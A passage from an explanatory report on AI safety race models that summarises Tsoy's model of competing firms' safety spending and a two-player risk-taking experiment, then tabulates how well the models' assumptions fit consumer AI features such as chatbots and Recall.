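This is why Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. The finding does not mean that they spend as much as society would want, or that adding competitors always makes products safer. The supplier may spend too little even to maximize the industry's profit, because its customers keep part of the benefit of a safer model.

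This result differs from those of the race models because of two assumptions. Tsoy's model assumes that a business pays for its own accidents, so safety can save it money. It also assumes that safety training doesn't delay a launch or make the chatbot less attractive. Both assumptions are reasonable for an agency whose chatbot misquotes a refund policy, since the customer complains and the agency pays. They fit Meta's companion chatbots poorly, because any legal cost came years later and Meta loosened its limits to make the chatbots more engaging.

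Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum standard raises spending on safety. But a strict standard cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

### What players did when they fell behind

Among these studies, only the two-player experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han observed people. The game's details help explain why so many participants took risks.

Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. In each round, a Safe player earned 1 if the rival was also Safe and 0.6 if the rival was Unsafe. An Unsafe player earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, and moved half a step further than a Safe player. The risk of losing everything rose with the share of rounds in which a player chose Unsafe. In the group with a 60 per cent ceiling,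 the risk was 60 per cent for a player who chose Unsafe in every round and 20 per cent for one who did so in a third of them.

A lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize of 100. Two players who were Safe for nine rounds would tie and earn 59 each. If one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round and the other never responded, the switcher would win 110.4, with only a 7 per cent chance of losing it under the 60 per cent ceiling. The switcher would therefore earn about 103 on average, and still about 99 under the 90 per cent ceiling. A little risk was very profitable in both groups, which may be why they chose Unsafe about equally often.

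Trailing players were modestly more likely to choose Unsafe. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. If a level player would choose Unsafe half the time, a player one step behind would choose it about 57 per cent of the time. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, this pattern disappeared, and players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. These estimates are less certain than the estimated effect of the rival's last move.

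A player's first choice also predicted later ones, so some of the risk-taking probably reflected the player's own tendencies more than the pressure of the race. The corporate equivalent would be a firm like Twitter, which ignored safety warnings both when it was copying a rival and when it was not.

### Which assumptions fit consumer AI features

| Assumption | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that is behind can catch up | Good | Meta, Google and Twitter all launched versions of features that rivals had released first |
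| Firms learn about a rival's work only after a delay | Good | Launches are public, but unfinished products, test results and cancelled features usually are not |
| Arriving earlier improves a firm's chance of success | Mixed | It matters more where friends or stored conversations keep users in place, but Reels succeeded two years late |
| Speed and safety compete for the same resources | Mixed | Testing takes staff and time, but a cap on conversation length costs little |
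| A firm pays for the harm its product does | Mixed | Customers and courts punish some failures, often years later, and other people bear many of the costs |
| Safeguards do not make a product less attractive | Mixed | Users want accurate advice, but some dislike limits on what a chatbot will say |
| A disaster at one firm ruins all of them | Poor | A scandal mainly hurts the firm responsible and may send its users to a rival |
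| Only the most advanced product is dangerous | Poor | Each copy can harm its own users, and a large platform's copy reaches more of them |
| A firm that stops cannot start again | Poor | Microsoft withdrew Recall and released it months later |
| Income from customers does not affect the race | Poor | Gaining and keeping customers is usually why a company copies a feature |
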